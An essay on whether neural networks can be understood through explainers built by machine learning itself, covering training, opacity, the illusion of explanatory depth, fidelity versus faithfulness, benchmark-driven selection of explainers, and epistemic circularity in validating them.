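# Whether a system can be understood by means of the methodology that produced it

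## How hard-to-understand models are made and what understanding one means

Machine learning produces computer programs by fitting them to examples, whereas an ordinary programmer writes out the rules. The best-known of these programs, artificial neural networks, recognise images, forecast the weather and write text, but the people who build them mostly cannot say how a given network arrives at a given output. Researchers in interpretability, or explainable AI, try to explain this. Most of their tools also come from machine learning, and according to one argument, this means nobody can rely on them for understanding. Judging that argument, or any explanation such a tool produces, requires knowing how a network is made and what it would mean to understand one.

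### How training works

A neural network is a long calculation built from small steps of the same kind, called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the neurons before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function that works roughly like a threshold. Stein and Raidl (2026) follow this standard description in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. The network's input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of every dot in a photograph, which passes through successive layers of neurons to produce output numbers, such as a score for "cat". The weights and constants, which stay the same for every input, are the network's *parameters*. An *activation* is the list of numbers that a layer computes for one position in the input, such as one word of a text, and it changes with every input.

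The designers choose the number of neurons and how they connect, but not the parameters. Those usually start at random values, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts them little by little to reduce the *loss*, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. A common choice of loss is the square of the difference.

The smallest possible model has one parameter, w, and multiplies its input by w. Suppose the correct answer for the input 2 is 6, and w starts at 1. The output is 2, the difference is 4, and the loss, which is the square of the difference, is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss, which here falls at a rate of 16 per unit increase in w. The training procedure therefore raises w by 16 times a small step size. If the step size is 0.05, the new w is 1.8, the output is 3.6 and the loss is 5.76. Another round brings w to 2.28 and the loss to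 about 2.07. After enough rounds, w is very near the correct value of 3, although no one entered that value. A large network is trained in the same way, but the procedure adjusts billions of parameters at once using a great many examples, and the right correction for each parameter depends on the current values of the others.

When training ends, the builders measure the network on a *test set*, examples kept out of training. They accept the network if it does well. Otherwise they change the step size, the number of layers, or something else, and train again. Training selects parameter values by a measured score, and the builders select whole designs between runs in the same way, so nobody needs to know why the selected values or design do better.

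### Every number in view, and no explanation

In the one-parameter model, the final value means that the output is three times the input. A single parameter in a large network has no comparable meaning. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, explain that scientists may know all the parameters, but so many neurons interact that no one can easily match their activity to features a person would recognise in the data. From here on, *opacity* refers to this condition, in which anyone with the file can read every parameter but nobody can say why the model gives the outputs it does.

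Opacity is partly a matter of size. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposes as a strict test of transparency that a person could work through the whole calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. A weighted sum of thousands of inputs fails this test, as does a very deep decision tree, while a compact neural network might pass. But a reader can misinterpret even a model small enough to read. Lipton's example is a weighted sum that predicts flu from vaccination status and other inputs. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who interprets that weight by itself can therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the vaccine, even though the weight is visible and clearly labelled.

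Stein and Raidl call the obscurity of the finished function *prediction opacity*. They distinguish it from *learning opacity*, the lack of understanding of how the parameters evolve during training. Training can surprise the people who run it, as in "grokking", when a network that memorized its training examples long before suddenly begins to do well on new ones. Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature: it is sensitive to its starting point (the initial random weights), each correction affects the next, and its course depends on the data. Networks would not learn the way they do without these properties, so some of the opacity may be irreducible.

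That is a conceptual argument from an analogy, and its conclusion applies most directly to the learning process. Someone who finds a short formula by luck can understand the formula without understanding how they found it. Conversely, for linear models, as Lipton points out, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but the resulting model may still be too long for anyone to take in. Stein and Raidl expect that understanding the learning process will also help explain the learned function, which seems plausible. Nearly all the explanations discussed below are of the learned function.

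### The kinds of explainer

Call the trained model that someone wants to explain the *target model*, and call any procedure or model whose output someone offers as an explanation of it an *explainer*. Most explainers give *post-hoc* explanations: they come in after training, and they work on a model that nobody built to be understood. They contain very different amounts of learning. In rising order:

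- Researchers can switch off a part of the target model, for instance by setting some neurons to zero, and watch what happens to the output. The tool itself involves no training at all.
- They can fit a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the target model's outputs, if only for inputs close to the one in question. This takes some training, but the result may be a short list of rules that a person can read.
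- They can train an additional network to break activations down into a few entries each from a long *dictionary* of recurring patterns. The hope is that many entries will correspond to something with a name.
- They can train a language model to take in an activation and write a description of it in English. Such an explainer may be as large and as opaque as the target model, and it may even be a modified copy of it.

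Every tool on this list except the switching-off was made, like the target model, by training on data to reduce a numerical error. The list runs roughly from tools whose results only an expert can read to tools whose results anyone can read, and the tools themselves become harder to inspect along the way.

### Understanding as an ability

A good explainer would give its user understanding, which the philosopher of science Petri Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, describes as the ability to draw correct inferences about what would have happened had things been different. A person can show that she understands something by controlling it, predicting what it will do, or explaining it to others. The wider the range of questions she can answer about it, the better she understands it.

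As a working definition, then, someone understands a trained network to the extent that she can say correctly what would happen if the input or the network were different in some respect, and why.

The last two words matter more than they may seem to. Suppose someone who owns a copy of the target model is asked what the model would do if the photograph were darker. She can darken the photograph and run the copy. She will be right every time, about any change to the input or the parameters, without understanding the model. Ylikoski also treats prediction as only one criterion, and holds that scientific understanding requires people to be able to state the principles behind what they predict. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* sets out a more specific list of abilities by the philosopher Alison Hills. A person who understands why something is so can work out what would follow if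 the facts in her explanation were slightly different, and she can find the right explanation for a slightly different outcome. The owner of the copy can do neither, because she has only outputs and no explanation to vary.

Beisbart describes a real case in which networks forecast the weather well, but nobody could learn from the forecast why the weather would turn out that way. In 2021, Weyn and colleagues trained networks to forecast four weather variables over the globe from earlier values of the same variables and a little information about terrain and sunlight. An ensemble of 32 networks did only slightly worse than a leading conventional model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, although almost no knowledge of meteorology had gone into them.

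Not understanding a model can do practical harm, as in a medical case that Lipton takes from Caruana and colleagues. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk. This matched the records, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthmatics would get less care and the prediction would stop being true. A test set drawn from the same records could not have revealed this problem, but asking what would happen if asthmatics were treated like everyone else would reveal it.

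Beisbart asks whether people can understand the weather by means of a network, but his conditions also apply to understanding the network itself. The person must have an explanation, it must be largely correct, she must accept it and be able to reason with it, and she must be justified in accepting it. Philosophers disagree about the last condition. Hills, for example, does not require a person to know that her explanation is the right one. But someone who has just received an explanation from an explainer cannot yet tell whether it is correct, so she will want grounds for accepting it whether or not understanding requires them. Beisbart finds that scientists who use networks typically lack such grounds. A network might contain an explanation of the weather, and they would not know that it did.

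### The feeling of having understood

People also have a feeling of understanding, the "now I get it" moment. Ylikoski treats this feeling as a signal that they know enough and can stop searching. The signal is useful, but it can be wrong.

The best-known evidence for how often this happens comes from experiments that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. Participants first learned to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they knew how something works. According to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the training used a crossbow and gave examples of explanations that matched a 1, a 4 and a 7. According to Gaviria and Corredor's *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024), participants then rated themselves on 48 items, including zippers and can openers, and wrote step-by-step causal explanations of how four of them work. Next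 they were asked a question that required knowing the mechanism, and finally they read an expert's explanation. After each of these stages, according to Ylikoski, they rated again how much they had known at the start.

The ratings fell, and Ylikoski reports that participants were often shocked at their own ignorance. Gaviria and Corredor quote a Cohen's d of 0.49, or a drop of about half a standard deviation, which Johnson and colleagues calculated from the second and third of the original studies. That is a moderate effect, with plenty of overlap between the ratings before and after. More tellingly, people's ratings changed little or not at all for facts such as capital cities, for the plots of films, and for procedures such as cooking pasta. People specifically overrated their grasp of mechanisms, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth.

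Keil's suggestions about why people overestimate their understanding apply rather well to neural networks. One is that people mistake high-level understanding for understanding of the levels below. For example, they know that the brakes stop the car and feel that they know how brakes work. People can make the same mistake with a label such as "this part of the network detects sarcasm". Another suggestion is that people find it hard to test whether they know how something works, because it isn't obvious when an explanation is complete.

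Popular accounts are too certain about how much of the drop comes from people discovering their ignorance. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the average when people rate again, which could also explain the drop, and Wilson notes that no one had tested this directly. The steady ratings for facts and film plots count against this explanation, provided they started out about as high. In an experiment by Meyers and colleagues, which Wilson also reports, participants who merely copied out an explanation lowered their ratings too, though by less. Wilson then had people explain six devices and re-rate twelve, and the ratings fell even further for the six they had not explained. She takes this as a sign that the reassessment spreads from one device to others, but it could equally be a general loss of confidence that has little to do with any particular gap the writing exposed.

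The wording is also a problem. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that, in ordinary English, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair a phone with it. If participants first rated their ability to use a thing and later rated their knowledge of its insides, their ratings would drop simply because they were answering a different question. Whatever makes the first rating high, it is still a poor guide to what the person can explain.

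Experts can also have the illusion of understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite work by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday topics. Ylikoski argues that working scientists are in a worse position than Keil's participants, because they have no expert text to compare their explanations with and journals give them no guidance on how to present one. He offers this as a hypothesis, without measurements. Not every gap in an explanation is an illusion, since scientific explanations are always incomplete, as Heck (2026) observes in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*. A scientist has the illusion only if she believes her explanation goes deeper than it does, so one who treats hers as provisional and tries to refute it is not deceived. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) conjectures that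 AI systems could encourage this belief, because people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one when they trust its source. The conjecture is especially relevant to AI systems that write explanations in confident English.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and ground truth

If the feeling of understanding does not test an explanation, another test is needed. Suppose a bank's program approves every loan applicant who earns more than 30,000 a year and rejects the rest. Of a hundred applicants, fifty earn more than that, and 48 of those own a car. Of the fifty who earn less, two own a car. An analyst who sees only the applications and the decisions fits a surrogate rule that approves applicants who own a car. The rule's *fidelity*, the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the program, is 96 per cent. That seems high, but the program does not use car ownership to make its decisions.

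The surrogate is nonetheless wrong about what the program does. If an applicant with a good salary sells her car, the surrogate switches to a refusal, but the program still approves her. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation identifies what actually produces the output, and the car rule has none. A second surrogate might be "approve if income is above 40,000". If fifteen of the hundred applicants earn between 30,000 and 40,000, it disagrees with the program on all fifteen, so its fidelity is only 85 per cent. But it uses the right quantity and is wrong only about the threshold. It correctly predicts that selling the car makes no difference, and it correctly predicts the effect of most salary rises. An analyst who chose between the two surrogates by fidelity would choose the car rule, even though it is less faithful.

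The comparison is easy here because the program's rule is known in advance. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, known independently of the explainer being tested. In machine learning the phrase more often refers to the correct labels for the data, such as whether each of the bank's applicants repaid, which can be used to score the bank's program. Scoring an *explanation* of the program requires a different ground truth, the rule inside the program. Rozenblit and Keil had the equivalent for zippers and can openers because an expert could write down how they work, but nobody has written down the rule inside a trained network.

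## Stating the argument exactly

In 2017 Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, told an audience in Sydney that people often decide first and work out an explanation only when asked, so the explanation may not be the true one. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* quotes him as saying that machine learning "might end up being in the same place". Researchers would train one system to get an answer and then a second to generate an explanation.

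Norvig was not recommending this. He doubted that explanations were enough by themselves, and gave the example of a loan applicant who is told that she had too little collateral. That may be the real reason, or the lender may have disliked the colour of her skin, and she can't tell which from the explanation. A bias of that kind shows up only over many decisions. TechCentral.ie's *Google's research chief questions value of explainable AI* (2017), a fuller version of the same report, adds that he also suggested changing the input a little to see whether the output changes. Some people would replace explanations altogether with such checks. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) considers that option and rejects it, partly because measures of bias and fairness have their own limits and partly because scientists have other reasons to want to understand a model.

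Peng (2017) replied to Norvig within weeks on the blog Simply Statistics. *The Machines Learn But We Don't* asks why people don't simply use the second, more explainable model if it can predict the outcome. This is a good question about a surrogate, which produces the same kind of output as the target model and could replace it with a small loss of accuracy. It applies less to an explainer that only comments on the target model and can't replace it. An early system of that sort, mentioned in Computerworld, described a network's image recognition in words. It had access to the network's internal state, but its makers warned that its explanations might not match the network's reasoning.

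Peng also complained that there is no agreed way to hold a machine accountable, as there is for a person. Finally, he said that on Norvig's picture the machines do all the learning and people learn nothing about the data or the process that produced the data. That goes further than Norvig did, since he allowed that an explanation made afterwards might be right. But Norvig's proposal gave no reason to expect such an explanation to be right, and the arguments below try to show that there is none.

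### Hankins's dilemma

Peter Hankins stated the problem more sharply in January 2019, in Conscious Entities' *Explaining to humans*, a blog post about Been Kim, a researcher at Google Brain who was building a system to explain neural networks to people. Hankins thought that this ought to be impossible. His reasoning comes to five steps:

1. A deep learning system may work by a method that no person understands, and until someone understands it, nobody can be sure that it won't suddenly fail.
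2. Researchers can get an explainer for the system either by training one or by writing one by hand.
3. If they train it with the same techniques, nobody will understand the explainer, so the worry about sudden failure applies to the explainer as well.
4. If they write it by hand, they must already understand the system.
5. So an explainer is either something that nobody can be sure of, or something that nobody could write until they no longer needed it.

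Step 3 is true of some trained explainers and false of others. A language model that describes activations in English is as hard to understand as the model it describes. A six-rule surrogate also comes from training, but anyone can read it. Even when the explainer is opaque, the worry is about certainty. Hankins accepts that people could check over time whether the explainer correctly identifies the systems that later fail, but he calls the result "provisional" because a sudden failure would remain possible. But people usually trust instruments because they have a good record, including many instruments they don't understand.

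Step 4 is the weaker half, and Hankins himself raises the objection to it. People may not know how a given network does a complex task, but they know in general how networks operate, for instance that the output depends on factors in the input. This general knowledge is enough to write some explainers. For example, someone can write a short script that switches off neurons one by one without knowing what any of them does.

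Still, this script produces only a table of effects. Somebody has to turn the table into an explanation, and for a large network the table may be too long for a person to read. Researchers will then be tempted to train a model to read it, which leads back to step 3. So the dilemma doesn't prove that explainers are impossible, but it does identify a real difficulty. The tools that people can write without understanding the target model mostly produce measurements, which still have to be interpreted by other means.

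### A second version, about research practice

The argument can also start from how researchers choose what to keep. In this version it doesn't matter whether anyone understands the explainer.

1. Researchers in machine learning keep the models that score well and drop the others.
2. A model can score well without being intelligible to anyone.
3. Researchers choose explainers by their scores too.
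4. An explainer can score well without its explanations being true.
5. So this practice is not a reliable source of true explanations.

The first two premises have good support. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes a field in which the main sign of progress is the top score on a benchmark, a standard test on which researchers rank their models. This rewards people for building the next model more than for understanding the present one. When a new model takes the lead, interest in studying the old one drops, even if it is still widely used. For the second premise, the paper gives the example of models built during the pandemic to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Models with the best benchmark scores often relied on peculiarities of particular hospitals, such as the presence of medical devices. They still scored well because the score didn't depend on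 which features of the image they used. Koen Holtman, in a comment on Krueger's *Cars and Elephants* (2022), compares a neural network to a program written by an amateur who knew nothing about the subject and kept tweaking the code until it passed every test.

Biecek and colleagues also invoke Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Researchers work towards a benchmark, and the models learn to pass it without gaining the ability it was supposed to measure. Premise 4 is based on the thought that if this happens to models, it could also happen to explainers.

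### How researchers chose explainers in 2020

Premises 3 and 4 are claims about what interpretability researchers actually do. Two papers from 2020 give different diagnoses of what had gone wrong in the field by then.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that researchers relied too much on intuition. Their first case was the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an input that are supposed to matter most to the output. Most methods compute it from the slope of the output with respect to each part of the input. A map for a photograph of a cat might highlight the ears, leading the viewer to conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears. But many of these methods produced nearly the same map after researchers replaced the network's parameters with random ones. Leavitt and Morcos plausibly suggest that nobody had noticed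 because the methods tend to emphasise edges, which also catch the human eye, so the map looks sensible whether or not it has anything to do with the network.

Their other case was the single neuron. Researchers had found a neuron in a text-predicting network that responded to sentiment. When others switched it off, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well, which suggests that it did not rely mainly on that neuron. Switching off is an imperfect test, because the rest of the network developed during training with the neuron present. In earlier work Leavitt and Morcos had therefore added a term to the loss that penalised neurons for responding selectively to particular classes of input. Many researchers had treated this selectivity as a key to how networks function, but the resulting networks largely did without it, and some performed better.

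Leavitt and Morcos blamed vague hypotheses, seductive pictures and a lack of checks on the methods. They also thought researchers measured too little and seldom ran controlled experiments on whether explanations helped anyone. Their diagnosis fits premise 4 but not premise 3, because the explanation methods they criticised had become popular by looking right, and they proposed more measurement as the remedy. Someone who blames the trouble on chasing scores therefore can't simply cite them in support.

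Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, come much closer to the argument's own diagnosis. They tested explanations that give each input feature a number for its importance. In each of ten rounds, participants saw explanations of two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings, and had to say which model would be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The final test used New York listings, so the experimenters knew which model was better. Some of the 796 participants got a placebo, a chart of randomly generated importances.

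Participants shown the placebo chose correctly 54.8 per cent of the time. Those shown SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the input features, did so 61.6 per cent of the time. Two simple models that many researchers regard as inherently interpretable did no better than the placebo, at 50.9 and 54.2 per cent. The placebo's score is a reason for caution about such experiments, because a chart containing no information should give about 50 per cent. Dinu and colleagues suspect that some people simply picked the model with the lower displayed error.

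The paper ends by saying that the field has been "chasing benchmarks of proxy measures", such as the simplicity of a model, when it should have been asking whether explanations help people. The experiment supports part of this, since it shows that some well-regarded explanations were of little use to novices on one task. It didn't measure why researchers had favoured them, so the remark about chasing benchmarks is a judgement by people who know the field. SHAP's lead of about seven points over the placebo also isn't negligible.

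Premise 3 should therefore be that researchers keep the explainers that do well by whatever standard their field rewards, which may be a score or a convincing picture. With that small change, both papers support the argument, because neither standard requires the explanation to be true.

The problem continued after 2020. *Position* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) finds that the vast majority of work on explaining models of the genome uses a single explanation method and reports only isolated successes. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the opposite failing, in which interpretability research has to outperform methods that explain nothing, and only the work that does so survives. The post doesn't measure this, but it suggests that a field can go from measuring too little to measuring the wrong things without ever adopting a good standard.

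The practice also has something in its favor. The people who exposed these failures were machine learning researchers using their field's own tools, and the penalty on selective neurons was a training technique. Leavitt and Morcos note that some critics of saliency maps went on to design more robust ones, in which other researchers then found serious limitations. They see this as ordinary scientific iteration, while a pessimist would see a practice that keeps producing convincing methods that turn out to fail. Deciding between these views requires knowing whether the later methods fail less often than the earlier ones.

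### What an explainer can share with its target

The phrase "the same methodology" can refer to three different relations between an explainer and its target model:

- **Shared technique:** the explainer, like the target model, came out of training on data to lower a numerical error.
- **Shared system:** the explainer is the target model itself or a modified copy of it.
- **Shared research practice:** people developed and selected the explainer in the way they developed and selected the target model, by trial and measured score.

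An explainer can have one of these without the others. A saliency map usually comes from a fixed formula, so it doesn't share the technique, but researchers may still have picked the formula because it did well on a benchmark. A team could also train an explainer but refuse to use it until it gave correct answers about models they already understood. That explainer would share the technique, but the team would have departed from the usual practice in the way that matters. If someone asks a language model why it gave a certain answer, the explainer and the target are the same system.

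Norvig's two trained systems share a technique. Hankins's dilemma depends on the explainer being opaque, even though he imagines building it with the same deep learning methods. His worry would also apply to an opaque explainer from a different source, but not to a trained list of six rules. The second version of the argument needs only a shared research practice, if "practice" is extended to include choosing by visual appeal. Neither version requires a shared system, which would raise the separate worry that the explainer will repeat the target model's mistakes.

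So evidence for one version of the argument may not support the other. For example, the failures of saliency maps support the version about research practice, but they are not evidence about whether a person can learn from an opaque explainer, because anyone who knows some calculus can follow how a saliency map is made.

### Whether the origin of an explanation matters

One might object that the second version commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. An explanation that researchers chose for its pretty picture may still be correct. This objection would defeat the argument if the argument were that explanations are false *because* of how researchers select them.

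But the conclusion is about reliability, and origin is relevant to that. If someone can tell the time only from a clock, learning that it has stopped removes her reason for believing the time it shows, though that time could still be right. Similarly, if the user of an explainer can't look inside the target model herself, how the explainer was chosen is a large part of her evidence about whether it is reliable.

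How an analyst found an explanation matters less once she can check it directly. The analyst who explained the bank's decisions by car ownership can run the program on the same applicant with and without a car. The decision stays the same, so her rule is wrong. If the decision had changed, that would have been evidence for the rule, and neither conclusion depends on how she found it. The argument from research practice is therefore strongest where nobody has checked the explanation directly.

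### Opaque by necessity or by neglect

Premise 2 is that a model can score well without being intelligible. It leaves open why so many successful models are opaque. Perhaps machine learning can't produce intelligible models for difficult tasks, or perhaps it could but developers haven't made intelligibility a goal. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, observes that the source of these networks' opacity is unclear, and examines which of five common network properties would be sufficient for which kind of opacity.

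Neglect of interpretable models explains some of the opacity. *How transparency changed over time*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a 2018 competition in which entrants had to predict credit risk and explain their predictions. The winners built a two-layer additive model that was simple enough for people to understand, rather than training an opaque model and explaining it afterwards, and its accuracy was competitive. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, quoted in The Next Web (2020), says that many researchers have given up trying to make interpretable models because they believe accuracy always suffers, and that their training is now in deep learning anyway. Customers also sometimes choose models for their intelligibility. In Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable*, the researcher Malioutov offers a corporate client an accurate neural network and a less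 accurate set of rules that he can explain, and the client takes the rules.

These cases involve decisions made from records with a modest number of meaningful entries. The Alignment Forum post warns that simple models can't be expected to do well when the underlying relationship is complicated, and no two-layer additive model has produced fluent English. Neglect is therefore a good explanation of why credit scores are opaque, but it may be only a small part of why language models are.

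The answer affects the argument's scope. If models are opaque largely because researchers have neglected intelligibility, researchers could get more intelligible models from the same practice by rewarding intelligibility, and they might get truer explanations in the same way. The argument would then count against what researchers currently reward, but not against trial and measured score as such. If difficult tasks require opaque models, changing what researchers reward in *models* would help less, but it would still be an open question whether they could choose *explainers* by a better standard.

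### Whether a score could measure understanding

The obvious repair is a score that an explainer can earn only by being right. Srinivas hopes for something like this in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*. Everyone in computer vision agreed that progress on ImageNet, an image-classification challenge, meant progress in the field, and he would like a challenge on which progress means better understanding of what goes on inside models. He adds that researchers would first have to agree on their goals.

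*Zach Furman's Shortform* explains why the lack of such a challenge is dangerous. No external benchmark will catch a mistake in interpretability, Furman writes, so researchers must design their own safeguards and can't adopt model builders' methods. I find this the most convincing account of what goes wrong when choosing by score is extended from models to explainers. It works tolerably well for image recognition because the score compares each output with a correct label. Explanations of a trained network have no such labels, and a surrogate's fidelity only measures how closely its outputs match the network's.

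A better score is at least conceivable. If understanding a model means being able to say what it would do if things were different, an examiner can test for it by giving people the explanation but no access to the model, asking them what would happen if the input or some parameter changed, and running the model to check their answers. Few sciences let researchers check answers this easily. But an explainer could score well by supplying a long list of predictions for likely questions, with no true account of why any of them holds. Unexpected questions and a limit on the explanation's length would make this harder but not impossible, and once researchers began to train explainers on the test, Goodhart's law would apply here too.

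Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretation could become a richer way of evaluating models than measuring behaviour alone, if people could trust it. The argument from research practice disputes that condition, so their proposal first needs some independent test of explanations.

### From "need not be true" to "unreliable"

The conclusion doesn't follow logically from the four premises, even if we grant them all. An explainer *can* score well without being true, but this doesn't mean that high-scoring explainers are usually untrue. Similarly, exams may be a fairly reliable guide to who knows the subject even though a student can pass by luck.

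An invented example shows what is missing. Suppose researchers try 100 explainers, of which 10 are faithful and 90 are not. (Faithfulness comes in degrees, but a yes or no will do here.) All 10 faithful explainers pass the field's usual test, but so do 30 of the unfaithful ones, so only a quarter of those that pass are faithful. If a stricter test passes the same 10 but only 2 of the unfaithful ones, 83 per cent of those that pass are faithful. Premise 4 is true in both cases, because an explainer can pass either test without being faithful, but the first test is a poor guide to faithfulness and the second is a good one.

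In general, if F faithful explainers all pass, and a fraction q of the U unfaithful ones also pass, the faithful share of those that pass is F / (F + qU). The argument works only if qU is large compared with F. This can happen if the test is lax, which makes q large, or if researchers try many designs, which makes U large. If they tried 900 unfaithful designs instead of 90, even the strict test would let through 20 of them, and the faithful share would fall from 83 per cent to a third. Being able to try many designs quickly and easily is one of the strengths of machine learning, but here it makes passing the same test weaker evidence that an explainer is faithful.

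These quantities have to be estimated from evidence, because the meaning of the word "methodology" does not determine them. The second version of the argument is an inductive claim about how often a certain way of working yields true explanations, and evidence can raise or lower its probability. Researchers can estimate q by applying explainers to models whose workings they already know and counting how many wrong explanations pass the usual test. The estimate may well differ between a saliency map and a trained describer of activations, or between a question about one input and a question about the whole model, so a bad record for one kind of explainer is only weak evidence against another.

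## When it matters that the explainer and the model share a method

To find out how many wrong explanations pass a test, researchers have to know which explanations are wrong. If they use another trained explainer to decide that, they seem to be relying on machine learning to show that machine learning is reliable. Whether this is circular depends on what they are trying to show and why they trust the other explainer.

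### Two kinds of circle

The simplest circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises. The philosopher William Alston calls this logical circularity in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). For example, "The network recognises cats by their ears, so the network recognises cats by their ears" is valid, because the conclusion can't be false if the premise is true, but it gives no reason to believe the conclusion.

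Alston is mainly interested in a less obvious circle. Suppose someone wants to show that the senses are reliable. She checks a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking, and finds that 97 per cent are true. One is that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, which she checks by looking out. She could use a camera, or have one instrument read another, but eventually someone has to look at a photograph or a dial. Her premises are about things like birds and trees, not about whether the senses are reliable, but she has to trust her senses to get them. Alston calls it *epistemic circularity* when someone relies on a source of belief to support the claim that the same source is reliable.

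He calls a source *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability needs premises from that source. Sense perception, memory and reasoning are probably basic.

Alston doesn't think that epistemic circularity always ruins an argument. Perhaps a person who sees a tree, and has no reason to doubt her eyes, is justified in believing that there is a tree without first showing that eyesight is reliable. If so, she is justified in accepting her premises and can become justified in accepting the conclusion. Requiring her to show this first would start a regress. If seeing the tree is not enough without a justified belief that seeing is reliable, then seeing it and having that belief should also not be enough without a further belief, and so on. Something has to be enough by itself, and Alston asks why it shouldn't be seeing the tree.

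The circular argument can't rationally persuade anyone who really doubts the senses, since she will doubt the premises as well. Alston thinks this defect matters little for the theory of knowledge. It matters more for explainers, because people test an explainer when they are in doubt. In a later passage, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes, Alston admits that a crystal-ball gazer could use the same defence. If crystal balls are reliable, then their record, as seen in a crystal ball, shows that they are. Such a record doesn't help anyone tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

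### Checking a gauge against itself

Jonathan Vogel published the standard example in 2000. Roxanne's car has a very reliable fuel gauge, but she has no idea whether it is reliable. She sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and then combines the two to conclude that the gauge was right this time. After doing this on many days with different readings, she has a perfect record for the gauge and infers from it that the gauge is reliable.

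Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The gauge, Roxanne's eyesight and generalising from many cases are all reliable, so reliabilism implies that she now knows the gauge is reliable. Vogel thought she plainly didn't know this, and concluded that reliabilism was false.

In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the trouble extends to every theory that rejects what he called the KR principle, which says that a source can give someone knowledge only if she knows the source is reliable. Without the principle, Roxanne gets her knowledge too easily. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that stopping her takes a stronger principle, one that requires her to know the gauge is reliable *before* she learns anything from it. But if this applies to every source, nobody can start learning, because people learn that a source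 is reliable by finding that some of the beliefs it gives them are true. Philosophers have known this as the problem of the criterion since antiquity, and they have not agreed on a solution.

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, offers an explanation of what is wrong with Roxanne's procedure that doesn't require a solution to scepticism. He calls it a no-lose investigation. Roxanne starts without justification for believing that the gauge is reliable. She can know in advance that her notes will give her no reason to think it *un*reliable, because whatever the gauge reads, she will write down that the tank agrees. Yet if the gauge is reliable, she is supposed to end up with justification for believing so. Titelbaum argues that, apart from some odd cases such as those involving memory loss, no correct theory of justification allows someone to gain justification for a claim from an investigation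 that she could know in advance wouldn't count against it.

Titelbaum's other example is a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders him to tell true stories of his conquests, or to invent convincing ones if he has none. The jester obeys, and every story happens to be true. The king still learns nothing, because he would have heard such stories either way. Roxanne could have learned something by putting a dipstick in the tank, because its reading could have differed from the gauge's. Titelbaum complains that people who recommend such "independent" checks say very little about what makes them independent.

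Some philosophers defend limited epistemic circularity. In *Externalist Responses to Skepticism*, Michael Bergmann calls a person's belief that a source is trustworthy epistemically circular if she depends on that source to sustain the belief. He argues that most theories that reject reliabilism give equally unsatisfying answers to a sceptic. According to *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), he also concedes that circular beliefs can't answer a person's doubts about her own faculties, but he thinks people don't have such doubts and so rarely need circular beliefs for this purpose.

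This defence won't help with explainers, because people doubt them and have reasons to. Cohen's *Bootstrapping* describes a view on which a table's looking red is enough to justify someone in believing that it is red, until they acquire a reason to think their colour vision is unreliable. After that, looking at more tables won't restore the justification. When researchers randomised a network's parameters, some saliency maps hardly changed. This gave users of those maps the same kind of reason for doubt, and producing more maps would not have removed it.

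### Where a trained explainer fits in

Suppose a trained explainer describes an activation in a language model as "the text is in French". A user reasons that the explainer is usually right about such things, so the activation probably does encode that the text is in French. Her argument isn't logically circular, because its conclusion isn't among its premises. It isn't epistemically circular either, because its conclusion is about the target model, not the explainer's reliability. This holds even though the explainer and the target model were both trained by gradient descent, just as an inspector can measure a steel beam with a steel ruler.

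It can matter, though, that a ruler and the beam it measures are made of the same steel. If both lie in the same hot yard, they expand in the same proportion, so an inspector can use the ruler to find out whether someone cut the beam too short, but not how much the beam has expanded in the heat.

Circularity can enter when a researcher tries to justify the premise that the explainer is usually right. Suppose she reads the description "French", writes down that the activation is about French, and records a match. Like Roxanne, she is using the source she wants to check as the evidence that it is right. Hardly anyone would do this so openly, but a researcher might ask another language model whether the descriptions are plausible, or trust a new explainer because it agrees with an old one. Whether that check is circular depends on why she trusts the other model. If her only reason is that it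 agrees with a third model, which people trust because it agrees with the first, she is still reasoning in a circle. When the explainer and the target are the same system, she might even ask it whether its explanations of itself are true. Thomas Reid ridiculed the equivalent in the eighteenth century, comparing it to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him.

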